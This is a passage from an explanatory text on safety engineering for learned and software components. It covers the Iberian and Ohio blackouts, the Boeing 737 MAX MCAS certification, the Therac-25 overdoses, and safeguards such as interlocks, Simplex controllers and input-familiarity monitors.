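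That conclusion goes further than the panel, which said its report was not meant to assign responsibility. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by an American research institute, draws more attention to the operator's decisions. It notes that the operator scheduled fewer voltage-controlling power stations than on any other day in 2025 and that its staff made more than 100 manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations, paid for the review, so both accounts come from interested parties. In April 2026 Spain's regulator opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and several power companies.

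The panel attributed the blackout to a combination of many failures. This explanation is more convincing than either side's because it accounts for both the weak voltage control and the early disconnections. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), one of the panel's 49 members came from Red Eléctrica, but its leaders came from Austrian and Hungarian grid operators that the blackout had not affected. The panel also tested a popular rival explanation, that Spain had too little inertia, the resistance to sudden frequency changes that heavy spinning generators provide. In its simulations, much more inertia would not have kept Spain's grid synchronized with the rest of Europe's.

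Part of the sequence of events will probably remain unknown. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not determine why some generators had disconnected, because their owners had no fault recordings.

### Where the panel wants more automation

When the voltage began its final rise at 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. The rest could have absorbed more reactive power, but staff had no time to connect it. The panel recommends automatic switching for these reactors. It also wants generators to respond to voltage automatically instead of absorbing a fixed proportion of reactive power, and emergency systems to detect rapid voltage rises as well as falling frequency.

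None of this requires machine learning. A reactor could connect whenever the voltage stays above a chosen level for a few seconds, and engineers could test that rule in advance. They would still have to coordinate these rules across reactors, because many reactors switching at once could cause a new voltage swing. The panel also wants operators to check protection settings and investigate unexpected disconnections on ordinary days, which could reveal a bad setting before it contributes to a blackout.

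The recommendations are voluntary, but Spain has started to change its voltage control. By April 2026, generators with a total capacity of 12.5 gigawatts were providing a new voltage control service, according to Red Eléctrica's *28 de abril, un año después* (2026). Renewable, cogeneration and waste plants made up 4.5 gigawatts of this.

### The alarm that stopped in Ohio

In Spain, the generators disconnected too quickly for operators to intervene. In Ohio on 14 August 2003, operators had more than an hour but did not know that anything was wrong.

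The utility FirstEnergy used a program that gave its control room visible and audible warnings when equipment on the grid changed state. The program stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m., according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The operators received no warning that it had stopped. The computer support staff restarted a server after learning that it had failed, but they did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again.

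Between 3:05 and 3:42 p.m., three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Each loss shifted more current onto the remaining lines. People at neighbouring grid organisations called about signs of trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarms and thought their system was sound. Just after 4:05, another major line disconnected because its protective relay responded to heavy current and low voltage as if there were a short circuit. The failure then spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario within minutes.

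The task force concluded that cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that last line failed could have prevented the wider blackout. Operators are reluctant to black out part of a city, and FirstEnergy's had no apparent reason to do so, because they didn't know their alarm program had failed and took the absence of alarms as evidence that the grid was healthy. Nurses also learn little when a sepsis model that misses most cases gives no alert, but they at least know that the model is running.

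IT World Canada reports that the task force's interim findings said the software failure "may have contributed significantly" to the outage. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of North American grids, objects to naming a failed alarm processor or a tree as the cause and blames the decisions of the people and organisations responsible. The two views are compatible, because the software did fail, but FirstEnergy could have trimmed the trees and given its operators a way to tell whether their alarms were working.

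### From blackout to death

A blackout can kill people by stopping medical equipment or by leading them to rely on generators and candles. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) cites a Spanish news agency's report that the authorities were investigating five deaths after the Iberian blackout. Three members of one family in Galicia may have inhaled carbon monoxide from a generator. A woman in Valencia died after problems with her oxygen machine, and another person died in a fire started by a candle.

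China Daily's *Power outage causes 7 deaths in Spain* (2025) reports seven deaths. Its headline attributes them to the blackout, but the article says the authorities were still investigating whether there was a link. Both reports appeared within two days, and neither gives an official toll.

Counting individual cases also misses deaths that nobody connects with the power cut. A person with heart disease might die after climbing many flights of stairs, and the death certificate would probably mention only the heart disease. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) avoided this problem by comparing the number of deaths in New York City during the 2003 blackout with the number expected from the weather, the season and long-term trends. It estimated about 90 extra deaths. Accidental deaths rose by 122% (confidence interval 28% to 287%) and deaths from disease by 25% (12% to 41%).

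The estimate depends on how well the researchers predicted the number of deaths in a normal mid-August in New York, and it can't identify which deaths the blackout caused. But even the lower limits show a clear increase in deaths. Because disease is a much more common cause of death than accidents, most of the extra deaths were from disease. A count limited to generator fumes, fires and failed oxygen machines would therefore probably understate the harm in Spain too, although the weather there was mild and New York's figure can't be applied directly.

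### What learned models do in a grid

Grid operators use learned models mainly to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar plants. People decide how to use these forecasts, but they may act on them many hours before anyone can see that they were wrong. Red Eléctrica, for instance, uses expected demand to decide how many conventional power stations it needs for voltage control. If a forecast overestimated demand, whether or not it came from a learned model, planners would expect heavily loaded lines and could schedule too few stations to hold the voltage down.

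Other models detect unusual patterns in measurements, such as the start of an oscillation, or approximate slow grid simulations so operators get results sooner. Some researchers also want models to recommend switching actions. The French grid operator RTE has run competitions, called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which machine-learning programs operate a simulated grid. The protective devices that disconnect lines and generators still mostly use fixed thresholds.

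Investigators have not traced any widely known blackout to a machine-learning model. This is only weak evidence that such models are safe, because most have had little direct control over the grid. A bad forecast could also contribute to an outage without appearing in the sequence of disconnections. Even the records of physical equipment can be missing a lot of information, as the Spanish investigation showed.

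The Iberian blackout would also have been difficult for a learned model to anticipate. It was the first of its kind in Europe, so past operating data contained no comparable collapse. Developers could train a model on simulated collapses, but the simulations would need to include the rooftop solar systems that disconnected as the voltage rose. Neither Red Eléctrica nor the local network companies could monitor most of those systems. A model trained on simulations that omitted them would probably have underestimated how fast the voltage could climb.

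### The case for AI in the control room

Software could have helped the Spanish operators most in the half hour before the collapse. They were trying to stop the oscillations, and each remedy affected the voltage across the country. EPRI notes that the tools operators use to check the security of a grid often run only every five or ten minutes, so operators can take several switching actions between runs. A model trained to imitate the full simulation could estimate each action's effect before operators took it. It might have predicted that reconnecting another line would leave too little capacity to absorb reactive power, and recommended connecting a reactor first.

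In Ohio, a separate program that compared measured power flows with expected ones might have detected the disconnected lines while the alarm system was down. It would have needed its own computer and data feed, because a program on the failed server would have stopped too. A learned model could do this, but so could a conventional calculation.

The strongest argument for AI is that grids are becoming harder for people to supervise. Thousands of small generators now change their output within seconds, often in response to market prices. Refusing better forecasts or faster simulations is also risky, because operators would make the same decisions with less information. But nobody has tested whether a machine-learning adviser would have prevented either blackout, and engineers could fix the slow reactors and faulty protection settings without one.

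### Human approval and fallback

In guidance from December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies accept that AI can be useful in operational technology but recommend keeping people responsible for safety. They warn against letting language models make safety decisions. Under this advice, a model could still summarise maintenance reports for a grid operator, but it should not decide whether to disconnect a power station, because a fluent answer can be wrong and nobody can test all the answers it might give.

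Human approval would suit a system that recommends how to respond to an oscillation, because operators in Spain had several minutes for each decision. Operators would need to see the predicted voltages and have an independent way to check them, or they could end up approving whatever the system suggested.

However, it can't protect a grid once a cascade is under way. The Granada and Badajoz disconnections were about 20 seconds apart, and the next group began less than a second later, so protection at that speed has to be automatic. The guidance's warning is a reason to use simple, tested rules for that protection and to keep learned models in an advisory role, where there is time to correct mistakes.

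In a control room, the fallback CISA recommends means keeping the ordinary alarms and simulations running and having staff practise working without the AI's recommendations. It also requires a signal that the AI has stopped or is using old data. FirstEnergy's staff could have watched the grid more closely by other means, but they did not know they needed to.

Operators also have to test the fallback under realistic conditions. After the Iberian blackout, some power stations had to start without supply from the grid and gradually restore power to the areas around them. Several attempts failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and voice communications broke down at some generators and local network companies. Spain's transmission grid was not fully restored until about 4 a.m. the next day. The panel wants realistic restart tests at least every three years. It also wants grid operators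 and key generators to have voice links that work for 24 hours without the public telephone network.

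## The Boeing 737 MAX and the certification of aircraft software

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a flight-control function called MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots faced several alarms at once. MCAS had no learned component, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had certified the aircraft. Regulators are now working out how to certify neural networks, starting from the process that approved MCAS.

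### One sensor and a repeated command

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to tip the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is already high. Too high an angle makes the wing stall, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, describes how MCAS worked. It was active only when pilots flew by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If the measured angle passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. Pilots could reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS tilted the stabilizer again if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later.

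Each aircraft had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. On Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. A mechanic had fitted the left sensor, a repaired part, the day before, and AVweb's *Lion Air* reports that Indonesian investigators found its calibration was 21 degrees out. Lowering the nose did not bring the reading back to normal, so MCAS kept repeating the command, as with the slimed chlorine probe.

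The crew reversed the first two commands and then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. MCAS does not act when the flaps are extended, but after the crew retracted them, it pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered every command but did not fully reverse the last few, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

Small shortfalls in the pilots' corrections add up quickly. In an invented example, each automatic command moves the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees, and the pilots move it back by 2.0 before the next one. After eight rounds the stabilizer is 4 degrees out of place, and the pilots have to pull much harder to keep the nose up.

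A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told them to use two cutout switches, which disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the symptoms and told pilots to use the cutout switches. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used them on 10 March 2019, after a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS twice. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and the switches had also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim. The flight data suggest that the switches were back on about half a minute before the crash. MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

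MCAS responded to the false angle as Boeing had designed it to. But the dives violated Boeing's own broader requirements for the system, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

### How severity sets the standard of proof

Aircraft makers list the ways each function could fail and grade each failure by its worst plausible effect. The grade determines how rare the failure must be and how rigorously engineers must develop the function, as Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains. The second of these is the design assurance level, which does a similar job to the safety integrity levels of industrial equipment. The usual values for airliners are:

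| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Design assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Reduced control, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

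A dangerous failure can therefore be accepted if its severity is graded too low. In a fleet that flies a million hours a year, the limits allow ten major failures a year but only one catastrophic failure in a thousand years. Under FAA guidance quoted by the House Committee, the failure of a single component should not cause a catastrophe.

Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS command in normal flight as a "major" hazard, even if the command moved the stabilizer as far as MCAS could. A "catastrophic" classification would have ruled out a design that depended on one sensor.

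### Why the grade stayed at "major"

The first version of MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and it acted only at high speed when both the angle of attack and the G-force were high. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees. According to the NTSB's description of the delivered version, the angle of attack was the only measurement of the aircraft's motion that had to be high, so a false angle reading was enough to trigger MCAS.

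After this change, Boeing's pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator and kept the grade. To test an unwanted command, Boeing moved the simulated stabilizer directly, without simulating a faulty sensor. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turning and felt the controls grow heavier. They did not experience the other effects of a false angle reading, such as the control column shaking to warn of a stall and messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews of both accident flights had to deal with all of these effects.

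The grade also depended on pilots acting quickly. Boeing expected them to recognise a runaway stabilizer, a known fault with its own procedure, and respond within about four seconds. In a simulator test in November 2012, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in an internal document that it updated six times between 2015 and 2018, but it never told the FAA, according to the committee. Even one slow response matters if it can destroy the aircraft, because the risk then depends on how often pilots are slow, not on their typical time. Nobody had measured how often pilots are slow with all the alarms sounding. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review's report by an international panel of regulators, found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on pilots' reaction times.

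Boeing's engineers had noticed weak points in MCAS. One asked in December 2015 whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS undoing his trim, another engineer wrote that a pilot could fight it and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but did not consider this a safety issue. Participants in a review meeting that month concluded that other systems would react to a false angle-of-attack reading and that the effect of MCAS was small in comparison. Boeing later said its experts had judged that crews could manage repeated activations with well-understood techniques.

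Boeing had already built a safer MCAS for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker. It used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the stick.

Boeing was not responsible for every weakness. The Indonesian investigators blamed a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* notes that the missing log entry was one of the investigators' nine contributing factors. The earlier Lion Air crew survived the fault, but they had a third pilot to help, and the Ethiopian crew used the recommended switches and still crashed. The NTSB holds that systems should limit the consequences of human error, which is more realistic than expecting every crew to make the right diagnosis.

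### What the FAA left to Boeing

The FAA lets some employees of aircraft makers do certification work on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It had at first kept two safety analyses covering MCAS for its own review, but delegated approval of both in the last months before it certified the aircraft in March 2017.

Delegation was part of the problem, but the FAA also had incomplete information about MCAS. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing trim system, because calling it new might mean "greater certification and training impact". On the morning Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the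 House Committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it.

Boeing says it told the FAA repeatedly that MCAS now operated at low speeds, and that FAA staff saw it do so in flight tests. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the information had gone to separate groups in fragments and that some certification documents were never updated, which is compatible with Boeing's account. The panel believed that if FAA engineers had known the details, they would have demanded a special paper on MCAS, which would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise the nose. The certification produced 88 such papers, none specifically about MCAS.

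After the Lion Air crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no breach of the rules. If so, the rules were inadequate. In September 2019 the NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations. It wanted the makers of all airliners to consider every alert a fault could set off when they assume pilots will respond to that fault quickly. It also asked for tested methods of checking such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that show pilots which action is most urgent. Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both angle-of-attack sensors.

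### How DO-178C traces code

The probability limits in the table apply to hardware. Engineers can measure how often a sensor fails, but a program gives the same wrong answer every time under the same conditions. Aviation's software standards deliberately avoid failure rates, as Pai notes. They instead require a careful development process, which is stricter at higher design assurance levels.

The main standard for software on board aircraft is DO-178C, and its central tool is traceability. For a function like MCAS, a simplified trace would start with the requirement that the aircraft lower its nose if the angle of attack is too high. Engineers turn this into a precise software requirement, such as "if the autopilot is off, the flaps are retracted and the angle exceeds the threshold for this speed, command nose-down trim". A programmer writes code for it, and testers check the command at angles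 just below and above the threshold.

Reviewers also trace backwards, from a piece of code to the requirement it serves. If they find no requirement, the code may do something nobody asked for, and the developers have to justify or remove it.

Developers also measure how much of the code their tests exercise. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For the function above, one test would have the autopilot off and the angle too high but the flaps extended, and would check that the function issues no command.

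These checks are good at finding code that departs from its requirements, but much weaker at finding requirements that are themselves wrong. The rule that MCAS should act again after five seconds could have had a written requirement, matching code and a passed test. The British study of control-system incidents suggests that errors in requirements are common.

### Why the trace breaks for a neural network

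Pai's example of a learned component is a neural network that looks for "No Entry" signs through a camera while an aircraft taxis, so the system can warn a distracted crew. Engineers can still trace the program that runs the network to a requirement, which is to multiply the image's pixel values by a long list of numbers, called weights, and add up the results, layer by layer. But training sets the weights, which determine what the network recognises. No single weight corresponds to the requirement to detect a sign, so a reviewer can't say what any one weight is for.

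Measuring how much code the tests run also becomes nearly useless for a neural network. A single photograph can make the program execute almost every statement, whether or not it contains a sign. Tests could therefore cover all the code and still provide almost no evidence that the network recognises a sign in heavy rain.

The requirements are incomplete too, because nobody can write down every way a sign might look when it is faded, tilted or half hidden by a truck. The training images fill that gap. SAE International and EUROCAE's slides on their draft standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe the result as a low-level, machine-developed design that engineers cannot trace directly to what the function must do. To correct a missed sign, engineers have to change the data or the training, which can alter the network's output for other images.

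Failure rates become useful again at this point. A trained network that no longer learns is deterministic, so it always gives the same answer to the same image. But the images it meets vary, and Pai defines its probability of failure by how often the difficult ones occur:

P(failure) = Σ *w*(*x*) · P(*x*)

Here P(*x*) is the probability of meeting image *x*, and *w*(*x*) is 1 if the network gets that image wrong and 0 otherwise. The rate can therefore rise without any change to the software, for example if an airline starts flying to airports with older signs.

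Pai uses this to derive a target for the network from the severity of its failure. Losing the warning is a minor failure because pilots still watch for signs themselves, so the limit for the whole warning function is 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. An analysis of everything that could disable the warning allots 4 in 10,000 per flight to signs that the learned component misses. Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 because a flight passes two such signs on average.

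The component examines 12 images of each sign. Suppose it confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. If the network missed 10% of images at random, the component would overlook about one sign in 20,000, well within the target of one in 5,000. But images taken moments apart are alike. If low sun hid one sign in 1,000 in all 12 images, the component would overlook five times as many signs as the target allows. Engineers therefore need to know both how often errors occur and whether they cluster.

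### Evidence about data, training and conditions

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has given the most detailed description of what could replace the trace. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system performs its function within a declared operating domain. For the sign detector, the domain might include daylight and rain but exclude snow. Developers would have to show how they selected and labelled the images and that the images represent that domain. They would then have to show that the network still works on images not used in training and under small disturbances, and monitor it in service for drift.

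*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) notes that EASA arranges this work in a W-shaped process. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and tests coming up the other. The W adds a second V for learning. Developers prepare the data, train the model and verify it. They then convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because the conversion can change its outputs.

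The agency divides AI into levels by the role of the person using it. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. The agency warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and wants regulators to ask whether people can realistically perform their expected role in abnormal conditions. Regulators could usefully have asked this about Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond in four seconds.

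These requirements are not yet binding. EASA proposed its first AI rules, covering Levels 1 and 2, in November 2025. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not yet responded to the comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the rules to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026 the agency also released a draft of its wider guidance that adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

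Pai points out that the guidance gives no method for turning a probability limit for an aircraft function into a performance target for a model. His sign detector is one attempt to do this, but it deals only with a minor failure. Testing a network directly against a limit of one in a billion would take far more data than anyone could collect.

### The draft standard

SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 for ED-324, which SAE calls ARP6983. The standard is meant to give developers a detailed process. The draft treats a model and its data processing as a single "machine learning constituent" with its own requirements, and it leaves the existing standards in place for the surrounding software and hardware.

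The first edition of the standard covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and requires the model to stop learning before it enters service. It also excludes functions above design assurance level C, so it does not cover learned components whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic.

This ceiling is sensible, but it relies on the severity grade being right. Boeing's grade for normal flight was "major", so a machine-learning version of MCAS would have fallen within the limit. Good evidence about training data would not have revealed the mistake, because it was in Boeing's assumptions about the sensor and the pilots.

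The standard is also late. EUROCAE once aimed to publish it by the end of 2025. SAE's first ballot, which closed in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments, and by August the target had moved to June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Worked examples of how to apply it are due in June 2027. The first edition leaves out human factors, which the committee is covering in a separate report that was also a draft.

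## Independent safeguards around a component that can be wrong

Aviation's draft standard for machine learning excludes functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. An older approach is to assume that a component may be wrong and add an interlock, a simple, separate mechanism that blocks the dangerous action whatever the component commands. In a microwave oven, for example, a switch cuts the power when someone opens the door, even if the timer is still running.

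### The Therac-25 overdoses

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had installed only 11 of the machines. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits, letters and government records.

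The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong as electron treatment did. The beam hit a metal target to produce X-rays, which then passed through a filter that absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable rotated the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter in place, it could kill the patient. In the earlier Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks guarded against this. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer, AECL, replaced many of them with software checks.

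In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a programming error meant the software could miss a change made during that time. It moved the turntable to the electron position but left the beam at X-ray strength. The machine then stopped, displaying "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units out of the 202 requested. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam came on again. The patient should have received 180 rads. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, and he died five months after the accident. Three weeks after the first accident, a second patient in Tyler received a fatal overdose because of the same fault.

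A different fault caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington. The software skipped its check of the turntable whenever one variable was zero. The program added one to this variable on every pass, but the variable could not hold a number above 255, so every 256th pass returned it to zero. The operator pressed a button just as it returned to zero, and the beam came on with no target in place. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

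The Therac-20 contained the same programming error as the machine in Tyler. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, the Therac-20's fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week when new students made typing mistakes. A physicist there eventually traced the problem to the software. The protective circuits had kept the beam off, so the error had been only a nuisance.

In September 1985, after the second overdose, a consultant recommended a separate sensor to verify the turntable's position. Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November. AECL did not install one, and four more patients received overdoses. In 1987 the company added the sensor, along with a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. The circuit covers more faults, since a sensor that checked only the turntable's position would not have detected the fault in Tyler, where the turntable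 was in a valid position for the wrong beam.

Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, criticises AECL for assuming that reliable software was safe. The program had worked tens of thousands of times before it injured anyone. The company's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the number. Correcting each error as it appeared did not make the machine safe, because a different error could cause the next accident.

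### Two channels that fail together

After the second overdose, AECL changed the switches that detected the turntable's position and announced that safety had improved at least 100,000-fold. Leveson suggests that the company may have multiplied the failure probabilities of a switch and the other interlocks. Multiplying them is valid only if the failures are independent.

The calculation for the waterworks' two chlorine probes applies to any pair of safeguards. Suppose a radiation machine has two protective channels, each able to shut off the beam alone. If each fails with probability *p* when needed, and a fraction *β* of its failures have a cause that disables both:

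P(both fail) ≈ *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and a tenth of those failures are shared, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081, so almost all of the remaining risk comes from shared causes. The table shows the same calculation for other arrangements.

| Protection | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared by all channels |
|---|---|---|
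| One channel | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two channels | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Three channels | 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Two channels, each ten times as reliable | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 100,000 |

A third channel adds almost no protection when the shared cause disables it too. Reducing the fraction of failures that come from a shared cause from a tenth to a hundredth lowers the risk with two channels to about 1 in 91,000, nearly as much as making each channel ten times as reliable would.

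The shared fraction can be close to 1 for software errors, as it is for copies of one trained network. According to *GURU* (2026), which proposes a safety architecture for AI agents, software faults common to identical copies are the main common-cause concern in nuclear plants' digital controls. The established defence is design diversity, or building the channels in different ways. Two different networks trained on the same images are only partly diverse, since neither has learned from cases the images omit. A clinician who checks an AI's output is not fully independent either, because automation bias can lead the clinician to repeat the AI's mistake. A fuse or a mechanical stop, by contrast, shares very few causes of failure with a neural network.

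### Handing control to a simpler controller

Shutting off the beam makes the Therac-25 harmless, but an aircraft has to keep flying. The Simplex arrangement, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, therefore pairs a complex controller with a simple, verified one. Crenshaw (2008) describes the aim as keeping the safety of the simple algorithm while gaining the features of the complex one.

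Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. A fast, unverified program sorts the list first. A verified checker allows it only to rearrange the items, then tests whether they are in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct, no matter how bad the fast program is.

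Commands to physical equipment are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. The Simplex monitor instead checks whether the simple controller could still recover if the equipment carried out the command. For the waterworks, suppose the limit is 4.0 mg of chlorine per litre and the simple controller gives a fixed moderate dose. After it takes over, the level may rise by another 0.4 before it starts to fall. The arrangement would then work as follows:

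1. Engineers calculate in advance that the simple controller can recover from any level up to 3.6.
2. The level is now 3.4, and the learned controller commands a larger dose.
3. The monitor predicts that this dose would raise the level to 3.7 within five minutes.
4. It rejects the command and hands over to the simple controller. A level of 3.7 is within the limit, but from there it could still rise to 4.1.
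5. The learned controller gets control back only when the level has fallen below 3.0, so that the two don't keep alternating.

The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its main control software is complex and specific to that aircraft, while the backup uses control laws from the 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. Sha writes that the main software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the backup can handle.

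Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied the arrangement to neural networks controlling two real machines. One was a pendulum that a motorised arm balances upright. The monitor combined the angles and speeds of the arm and pendulum into an instability index. The index is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the simple controller can certainly recover. The simple controller took over when the index reached 1 and kept control until the index fell to 0.1. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the network made it more unstable, and the simple controller then steadied it.

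The monitor checked the pendulum every two milliseconds but left out the prediction in step 3 because computing time was limited. A single bad command could therefore carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this but never saw it happen, probably because they had drawn the boundary cautiously. They also varied the parameters in their model of the pendulum by 5% and found no point on the boundary from which the simple controller would fail.

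The second machine was a small rover that a neural network steered along a corridor. As an obstacle came closer, the monitor limited the rover's speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. These laboratory demonstrations can't show how often such a monitor would fail on a road.

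### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Other monitors check whether the learned component's input resembles the data it was trained on. Arshadizadeh and colleagues used one such method, SafeML, in their simulated convoy to decide when to stop relying on the network that reads traffic signs.

Suppose the network classifies a sign as a 60 km/h limit. SafeML compares the brightness of the red, green and blue pixels in the new image with that in the training images of 60 km/h signs. For each colour it calculates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the brightness values would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. SafeML flags the image as unfamiliar if, for any colour, a distance that large would arise by chance in no more than 1% of random samples.

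One image that SafeML flagged showed a dark, partly hidden 70 km/h sign that the network had read as 60. In ten cases that the researchers list, SafeML flagged all six signs the network had misread and two of the four it had read correctly. A flag raised the estimated probability that the system was in its most critical state from about 4% to between 42% and 54%, enough to trigger the fallback. Without SafeML, a misread sign could leave a speeding vehicle classified as fully safe.

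Ten cases are far too few to estimate a detection rate, especially since the researchers deliberately concentrated on misread signs. They concede that SafeML sometimes misses errors but do not say how often. SafeML compares colours without considering where they are in the image, so turning a sign upside down would not change the distribution it measures. Signs for 30 and 80 km/h have nearly the same colours in the same light, so SafeML could easily miss an error when one is mistaken for the other. False alarms may also be frequent, because a single photograph usually has a narrower range of brightness than thousands of training images combined.

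### Where simple safeguards reach their limits

A safety rule for the Therac-25 is easy to write because a pulse of radiation above a certain strength is always dangerous. No such rule exists for a chatbot's medical advice or a sepsis alarm. Hospitals would not need a sepsis model if a simple rule could identify every patient about to develop sepsis.

A robotaxi needs perception software to apply even a simple rule, such as never moving towards a person. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for systems that use large AI models, and warns that perception errors carry over into the description of the surroundings that safety checks rely on. It recommends that perception software report "unknown" when it is too uncertain. If Cruise's software had reported the struck woman's position as unknown,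 a simple rule could have kept the car still.

The rule itself may also be wrong. Leveson and Turner attribute most computer-related accidents to faulty requirements. A team that writes the requirements for both the main system and its safeguard may overlook the same condition in both.

Engineers can sometimes limit the damage from a wrong decision without defining every dangerous decision. Sha gives the example of a pump that delivers morphine when a patient presses a button after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient's judgement, but the pump can refuse further doses for a set time. An insulin pump could also have a fixed limit on the insulin it gives in an hour. This would reduce the risk of a large overdose but would not protect a patient who received too little.

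A safeguard also needs a safe action to switch to, and stopping is not always safe. An inverted pendulum falls over if its motor stops, so its simple backup controller has to be able to balance it. A robotaxi that stops may block an ambulance. Sometimes no safe action is left, as when a pilot has flown into a canyon too narrow to turn in and too steep to climb out of. To prevent this, the safeguard has to intervene much earlier, or the operator has to keep the system out of such situations altogether.

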